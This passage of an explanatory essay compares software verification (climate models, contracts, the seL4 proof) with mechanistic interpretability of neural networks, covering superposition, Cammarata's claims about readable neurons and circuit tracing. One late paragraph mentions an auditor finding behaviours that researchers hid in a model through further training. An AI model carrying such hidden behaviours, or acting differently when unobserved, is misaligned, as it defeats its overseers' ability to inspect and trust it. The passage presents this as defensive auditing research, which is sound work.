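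Climate models are a harder case for him. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to work out how much each part of a complex climate model contributes to its successes and failures. The models have modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and so on, but these exchange values throughout a run, so the result depends on how they interact. Modellers also develop each module to work with the others they already have. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Kludges, the local fixes that Creel also describes, add to the difficulty when later code comes to depend on them.

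The fuzzy modularity of climate models is probably partly due to the real atmosphere and ocean, which constantly act on each other, and a model has to reproduce this. Newman thinks it is a sign of poor engineering. But when Pipitone and Easterbrook compared three climate models with three open-source projects, the climate models did well on defects per line, although the teams may have recorded defects differently.

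Lenhard and Winsberg may also overstate the difficulty. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that modellers do trace errors to particular components. When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave a model new emissions data, it produced surface temperatures that were too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the way it simulated cloud formation, which depends on particles in the air. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* (2023), a paper on AI in climate science, likewise says that modellers can sometimes attribute successes and failures to specific components.

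Modularity helped in that case because the scientists could change one module and leave the rest alone. But they still had to run the whole model hundreds of times to find the cause. Ideally, modularity would have let them find it by checking the cloud code separately.

### How contracts make the checks smaller

The parts of a program can be checked separately only if they interact through well-defined interfaces. An interface lists the functions that other parts may call, along with what each one takes in and returns. Someone reading one part then needs to know the interfaces of the others but not their code.

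Many interfaces also give the type of value a function accepts, such as a whole number or a list of dates. In many languages the compiler checks the types at every call without running the program, so the result holds for every path. A stricter type might have prevented the mistake with Python's integration functions that Creel describes. Ordinary types miss many other mistakes, such as swapping a height and a width, because both are numbers.

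A contract goes further by stating what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. In the four-line program above, the second half needs x to be nonzero, so the contract requires the first half to guarantee this. The first half has two paths, and the one that sets x to zero fails the check. The second half also has two paths, and both are safe as long as x is nonzero. The reader can therefore find the fault by checking each half separately.

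With only two branches, this takes four small checks, as many as there are complete paths. But with 100 branches in a row and a contract between each pair, a reader needs 200 checks instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Tony Hoare gave this kind of reasoning a formal basis in 1969. If one piece of code always turns condition P into condition Q, and the next always turns Q into R, then the two in sequence always turn P into R.

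Programmers usually write contracts for whole functions or modules, not for each branch. Suppose they divide the 1,000-line program into 20 modules of 50 lines, each with five branches. Each module has 32 paths, so there are 640 to check in total. For k equal modules the number is:

k × 2^(M/(kN))

If the modules stay a fixed size as the program grows, the number of paths to check grows only in proportion to the program's length.

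The saving disappears if the contracts leave out something another module relies on. A global variable that any function can change makes such omissions easy. In a climate model, programmers can specify exactly which values the cloud module passes to the other modules, but it is much harder to write a contract for those values that guarantees a realistic global temperature. Someone also has to find the right contracts, and Symons and Horner object that proofs of this kind often depend on human insight. The best evidence of how much work that takes comes from a small operating system kernel.

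### What it cost to prove seL4 correct

seL4 is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system, which controls memory and lets programs communicate. A team in Sydney proved that its C code does what a mathematical specification says it should. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, gives its original size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the code that starts the system. It ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered, and would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. No one on the team could keep all of it in their head, so they relied on a program called Isabelle to check every step.

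According to Klein (2009), designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 went into seL4 itself. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the kernel's 7,500 lines in less than a week, and 11 person-years is nearly 600 times as long. The team expected that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

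The proof shows much more than a careful reading could. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever path it takes. People found 16 defects in the code while using the kernel for student projects and adapting it to another processor. The proof of the C code then uncovered another 144, many of them simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification. The first 16 came from ordinary use rather than systematic testing, so the comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage. The seL4 project's website also cites a study of compilers in which researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which their tool could not find errors that produced wrong code.

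The team worked with two specifications, an abstract one describing what the kernel should do and a more detailed one describing how. Proving that the detailed specification matches the abstract one took eight person-years, and proving that the C code matches the detailed one took less than three. About 80 per cent of the effort in the longer stage went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every call to the kernel. Invariants work like contracts that all the kernel's functions share.

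There are more than 150 of these rules. Some require every reference to point to an object of the right type, and Isabelle could prove these automatically for large parts of the code. The rules that took the most effort to prove concern the kernel's own algorithms. For example, if one object refers to another, there must be a way to get back from the second to the first, so that the kernel can remove every reference to an object before deleting it. Any kernel function could break this rule, so the team had to check them all.

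The cost of later changes gives some idea of how the effort grows.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Effort to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell prototype changed, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the effort so far |
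| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, 17% of the original effort |

The reply permissions' share of the proof effort was more than three times their share of the code. The kernel had to create and delete them during ordinary communication, but the existing proof relied on careful limits on when creation and deletion could happen. The team had to change some invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. In these examples, the effort depends much more on how many other parts a change affects than on how long the change is.

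seL4 is also an unusually interconnected program for its size. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain that making a kernel this small leaves its parts highly dependent on one another. By then the code had grown to about 10,000 lines and the proofs and specifications to 480,000. Much of that growth came from proving more things, including security properties and the correctness of the compiled machine code, so it does not show how proof length depends on code length. The security proofs took significantly less effort than the original one because the team could work from the abstract specification instead of the C.

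At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a proof for the Linux kernel's 31.4 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years. The true figure could be much lower, since the tools now exist and many drivers have little to do with one another, or much higher, since nobody designed Linux with a proof in mind. The estimate also assumes that people write the proofs, and AI systems can now write them too. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes the group's attempts to extend proofs to larger systems, including generating code and its proof together.

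The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it would not rule out a flipped bit like the one Barr suspected in the Toyota. It also cannot show that the specification is what users want. But it can reduce how much other code people need to inspect. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, with suitable settings, can strongly isolate the programs running on it from one another. An engineer checking a critical program on such a system can then ignore most of the others, even if they contain millions of lines that nobody has read.

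## Whether single neurons have readable meanings, and how that changes with model size

An engineer can check one module of a program separately because somebody can say what the module is for. An engineer could check a neural network part by part in the same way if somebody could say what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, began with neurons, the obvious parts to try first. Its researchers still disagree about how much a single neuron means.

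Some neurons are easy to read. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, has a family of neurons that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* describes them as together covering every orientation and having no meaningful second function. Edges and angles activate them weakly, which is a natural side effect of detecting curves. A reader could label each neuron with the direction its curve faces, much as a programmer names a function.

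### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Deeper in the same network, neuron 4e:55 responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called such neurons a major challenge for reasoning about how a network works.

Neurons with several unrelated meanings make a network hard to inspect because the meaning of a weight depends on the neurons at both ends. If neurons for wheels and windows both have large positive weights into a neuron for cars, a reader can see how the network recognises a car. But if a neuron stands for "cat or car", a large weight leading out of it might be there for the cats, the cars or both. When two connected neurons have three unrelated meanings each, the weight between them has nine possible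 readings, and a chain of five such neurons has 243. The number of readings multiplies with each neuron in the chain, as the number of paths through a program multiplies with its branches.

### How more features than neurons could fit

Superposition has been the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons for several years. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' representations overlap. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a network representing m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d.

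The activations of d neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature is then a direction in that space, and it is strongly present when the point lies far out in that direction. Features at right angles to one another don't interfere, so a later layer can read each one separately. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to one another.

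It has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. To measure the overlap of two directions, take a vector of length 1 along each, multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. The sum is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose somebody picks two such vectors at random in 4,096 dimensions. We can turn the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and the overlap is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. The typical overlap is therefore:

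1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

That corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. In two dimensions the same formula gives 0.71, so random directions in a plane usually interfere badly.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than a limit ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so there is a set of about e^(dε²/4) directions in which no pair exceeds the limit. In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, about seven per dimension, and a limit of 0.2 allows at least 6 × 10¹⁷.

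A network could not use all of those directions at once, because small overlaps add up. If k features are active together at equal strength in d dimensions, the interference with any other feature is typically about √(k/d) times the strength of a real signal. With 40 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1, which a later layer can filter out. With 1,000, it is about 0.5. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. Many features of the world are sparse, since few photographs contain a violin and few sentences mention Portugal.

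If a network stores features this way, its neurons will be polysemantic. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and when there are more features than axes, several features must share an axis. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network stores features this way, since a neuron can respond to both cats and cars for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

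The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the idea its standard form. Its experiments used very small networks and artificial data, so the researchers knew which features existed. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover all five with a ReLU layer. The researchers varied how often the features appeared.

When the features appeared often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, and when they were very rare it arranged all five like the corners of a regular pentagon. The switch from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt, and the paper calls it a phase change.

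An example shows the benefit and risk of the pentagon arrangement. In this example, the five features, labelled A to E in order round the pentagon, each have a vector of length 1. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while vectors further apart overlap by −0.81. The ReLU layer subtracts 0.31 from every sum.

| Features present | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| A | A at 0.69 |
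| A and B | A and B at 1.0 |
| A and C | B at 0.31 |

The first two rows are good enough, and slightly longer vectors would bring the 0.69 up to 1. In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that is not. If each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of examples, two or more appear together in only about 2 per cent, and storing three extra features is worth the occasional mistake. If each appears in half the examples, two or more appear together in 81 per cent, and the network does better not to store the extra three.

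These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but they cannot show how much of it a large model contains, because nobody has a list of a large model's features to compare with its neurons. The 2022 paper reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean features. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features first. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many features found this way have much clearer single meanings than neurons do, and some affect the model's behaviour when researchers change them. The review still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

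### Bigger vision models were no easier to read in 2023

If networks share neurons between meanings because they have too few, larger networks might need to share them less. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this with people in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. People who can do this have understood something about the neuron, even if they can't put it into words.

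The researchers compared nine models and found no gain in readability from larger models, larger training sets, newer architectures or newer training methods. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

The test assumed that features line up with single neurons, so it could not show whether larger models had become easier to read along other directions. It also left out the largest vision model of the time, because its developers had not released the weights. Still, the experiment was careful and used independent judges, and in 2023 it gave no reason to expect that scale would make neurons clearer.

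### Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, announced that he had changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks have meanings people can read. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, calls it the leading company in AI interpretability research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a stake in the claim that people can learn to read networks, which is a reason to want outside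 checks.

Cammarata now says that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which the face of a cat and the front of a car have in common. Leiphone (雷峰网), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how he reached this conclusion. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an algorithm build an image that activated it as much as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at what lowered its activation, and found that balls, wheels and round faces did, while foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat raised it.

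Almost any two objects have some shape in common, so a description that fit only cats and cars would be weak evidence. The V-shape account is better supported because it also covers things outside the original puzzle, such as flames and water.

The other famous example in *Zoom In* was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a neuron for cars seemed to pass its signal into neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated ones, and that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and look symmetrical, including many cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

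### What changed in the last layer

The broader claim that most neurons in vision models are readable rests on retraining a network, since two reinterpreted examples would not be enough to show it. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

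If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, this should not have happened, because the new network has no more neurons than the old one. Cammarata blames the old result on faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and on weak tools, which made those layers look even worse.

He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in a small version respond to broad concepts, so one neuron may respond to many kinds of car. In a larger version, several neurons each respond to some of those kinds. Leiphone reports a harsher test that cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the ten neurons replaced ten separate curve detectors and responded to both curves and rings, and two others responded to various kinds of circles. The superposition account predicts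 instead that ten neurons with so much to represent would each respond to a jumble of unrelated things.

These results conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no benefit from newer architectures. The conflict may come from differences in the tools used or in the layers and networks the two teams studied. It may also come from the judges, since Zimmermann's participants had to make correct predictions about neurons they had no stake in. Giving Zimmermann's test to new participants with Cammarata's retrained networks would help settle the question. For now, van Rooyen (2026) reports in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts consider Cammarata's findings unverified.

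### Neurons in language models

Earlier attempts to read language models neuron by neuron had gone badly. Cammarata cites a 2023 study of a small one-layer model by the AI company Anthropic. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

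His preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters, are very different:

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Activations in these models can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. A neuron with one clear meaning when positive and a different one when negative therefore counts as two successes. This is a reasonable way to describe a neuron, but finding a clear meaning for 90 per cent of poles does not show that 90 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

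He also warns that the figures depend on how strictly one defines a single meaning. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge might count those as several meanings. The gap between 1.7 and 90 per cent reflects different models, better tools and a changed standard, so it doesn't measure how much language models have improved.

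Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If he is right, neurons in larger models still have readable meanings, but there are more neurons and their meanings are narrower. Reading a larger model would then take longer for much the same reason that reading a longer program does.

He thinks most of the remaining oddities come from what he calls recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron starts responding to things related to those it already responds to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would baffle anyone who hadn't seen the small, sensible steps by which it developed.

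This account calls for caution, because a series of small steps can connect almost anything to anything. It is convincing when researchers have saved copies of the network during training and can watch each step happen. Even then, it explains how the neuron came to have two meanings, but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell from that alone which meaning applies.

Predictions are a better test than explanations of whether a neuron has a readable meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and from the description alone, another model could tell a passage that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy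 test, though, because a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about Utah.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their Colorado neuron, for instance, has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

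In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, looks polysemantic because it fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

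Cammarata may be right that the neurons are readable, but that would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Llama 3.1 8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, and each of its roughly 459,000 neurons adds to that list along a fixed direction. At most 4,096 of those directions can be perpendicular to one another, so most of the neurons must add to the list along directions that overlap with others.

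### The replies

Some press coverage claimed more than the essay did. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, summarized the essay as claiming that people can precisely map how AI models "think". Researchers were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives the views of three of them.

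Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. As a comment on the evidence, this was fairer in October than in November, when Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, as did Shone and Dunlap. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

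Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that somebody can describe, while Hilton estimates how much people understand of everything a model computes, including how its parts work together. The field has no agreed unit for that understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as an expert's judgement that almost all the work remains. Cammarata says that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

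A more detailed reply deals directly with size. Tigges and colleagues had shown that their model got by with few neurons at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its selected blocks raised its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 per cent. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token. The results for ordinary models, which use all their neurons on every token, were:

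| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rises steeply. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about six working weeks to examine the neurons needed for a single token in the smallest model and more than two working years in the largest.

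This concerns how many neurons matter, not whether people can read them, so it does not affect Cammarata's claim about meanings. The group plans a separate study of his 90 per cent figure.

### Why readable neurons are not yet a readable network

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At one minute each, a person could read descriptions of them all in about 11 working years, whereas reading the Linux kernel at 200 lines an hour would take a century. AI agents can already write such descriptions, but someone who memorized them all still couldn't predict what the model will do.

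The exclusive-or network from earlier shows why. The two neurons in its middle layer have clear meanings: h₁ counts the ones in the input, and h₂ is active only if both bits are 1. The output depends on how the last line combines them.

| Last line | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂) | Exactly one bit is 1 |
| y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | At least one bit is 1 |
| y = ReLU(h₂) | Both bits are 1 |

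The neurons and their labels are the same in all three networks, so the labels alone don't show which of the three functions a network computes. With two neurons, a reader can find out by looking at two more weights. In a large language model, nearly any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer, and 1.3 million neurons make more than 800 billion such pairs. Most of the pairs probably matter very little, but a reader has to find out which ones matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, and a list of labelled neurons falls well short of that.

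A single fact can also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could read each contribution, but would have to add the contributions up to know whether the model would answer correctly. Even a complete set of neuron descriptions would leave out the attention mechanism, which moves information between the words of a text and does not consist of neurons in this sense.

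A rise of 2.9 per cent in loss is small across ordinary text, but a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts could disappear or change completely without moving the average. An inspector would expect to find such behaviour in weak activations and rare second roles. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters writes that people wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried, and that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the range of prompts one has to cover. A description based on ordinary text may be wrong for a strange prompt, even if it is accurate for that text.

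Readable neurons are useful even when nobody understands the whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training. The auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which narrowed the search, much as knowing the official test schedule narrowed it for the people who found Volkswagen's defeat device.

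## What it takes to trace a network's computation as models grow

At one weight per second, a person would need about 31,700 years to read a model with a trillion weights. They would also learn very little, because the effect of each weight depends on the other weights and on the input. In the nine-number network for exclusive-or, somebody could change four of the numbers together without affecting any output. The input matters because the network multiplies each weight by an activation, so when a unit outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect.

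Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular behaviour, such as closing a bracket. To find one, a researcher usually runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the activation of one part from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that part probably belongs to the circuit. Testing every part takes one experiment per part, and testing every connection takes one per pair of parts, so the work can grow much faster than the model.

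### Names in GPT-2 and letters in Chinchilla

The best-known early circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is Mary, the indirect object. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

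The full circuit is more complicated than this summary. Some heads make the right answer less likely, and others take over when researchers switch off the ones that normally copy the name. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, notes that each head has 64 channels and that the 2022 study did not try to explain the layers of neurons. Those layers hold about twice as many weights as the heads. Explaining one simple piece of grammar in a small model therefore took more than 1,600 channels and still left out most of the model.

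In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar techniques on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The number of pairs of heads in which one could pass information to the other rises from about 9,500 in GPT-2 small to about 13 million in Chinchilla. The team studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions and did find a small group of heads and neuron layers that produce the letter of the right answer.

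Working out what those heads respond to scaled up less well than finding them. The heads seemed to pick out an answer by its place in the list, such as third, but when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of what the heads did. The study also concentrated on the last steps, in which the model turns its choice into a letter, so it revealed little about how the model determines which answer is right.

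### Reading one network through another

Whole attention heads and layers do many unrelated jobs, and at the time most researchers thought the same of single neurons because of superposition. They therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to find smaller and cleaner parts. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations h at one place in a model into a much longer list z, which has one number for each candidate feature and is nearly all zeros. It then uses z to build ĥ, a copy of h. Training makes this total as small as possible:

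‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for active features)

The first term measures the copy's error. The number α sets how much weight to give to using few features. Increasing α reduces how many features each activation pattern needs at once, but makes the copy less accurate.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers amplified it, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. About 65 per cent of the features never became active in a large sample of text. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 100 working years to examine the rest, roughly as long as it would take to read the Linux kernel.

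Even that list was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that finding all the features with their method would take far more computation than it took to train the model. The list also covered only one layer and did not show how its features interact, so it did not explain any behaviour from input to output.

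The copies also lose a lot of what the model has learned. When researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's copy, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation, according to a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024). Bushnaq thinks many people miss this because papers report the damage as a rise in loss, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply but warned that converting loss into computation is difficult. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, so the damage could add up.

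### One word from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 the Anthropic team that had studied Claude 3 Sonnet traced computations from the prompt to the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the model.

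The researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention mechanism but replaces its neurons with a network called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder predicts the output of each layer of neurons from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at a single place. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

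The replacement model is a rough copy. With the largest transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original, a small 18-layer test model, on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the copy disagrees with the original too often to be trusted to explain it.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model used. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Since the error terms contain the difference, this match is guaranteed and does not prove that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation,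 which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size gives some idea of how much the features leave out.

The last step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the next token. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is:

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

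With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a reader can see which earlier features were responsible for it. Each feature is active for only some tokens, but the graphs are still huge. About 100 features are active for each token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000 active features and up to two million pairs of them. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would have 100 times as many active features and 10,000 times as many pairs.

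Nobody can read a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that contribute least to the output. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. A person then works out what the important features mean and groups those that play the same role.

One of these graphs describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link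 between Dallas and Austin would not lead to the capital of California.

The results for arithmetic are less tidy. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit, 5, and another estimates the sum at about 92. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91. The graph had the right general structure but did not predict every result.

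The experiments can also look more convincing than they are. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the way they change features guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph. They rely most on changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to agree with it.

### The hours behind each graph

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says that studying one circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a person who works 2,000 hours a year could study about 670. Each graph explains only one output token, so explaining every token of a 500-token reply would take that person about nine months. Many of those tokens would be predictable and not worth the effort, but a reader would first have to identify them.

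Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those examples show only a small part of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features, and the graph does not show which.

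With the attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. They suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which their method cannot explain.

If Cammarata is right that neurons already have readable meanings, researchers could skip the second network and avoid its errors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their other steps also give useful results with ordinary neurons, though transcoders gave them clearer and smaller graphs. Using neurons would still leave the attention patterns unexplained, and each graph would still apply to only one prompt.

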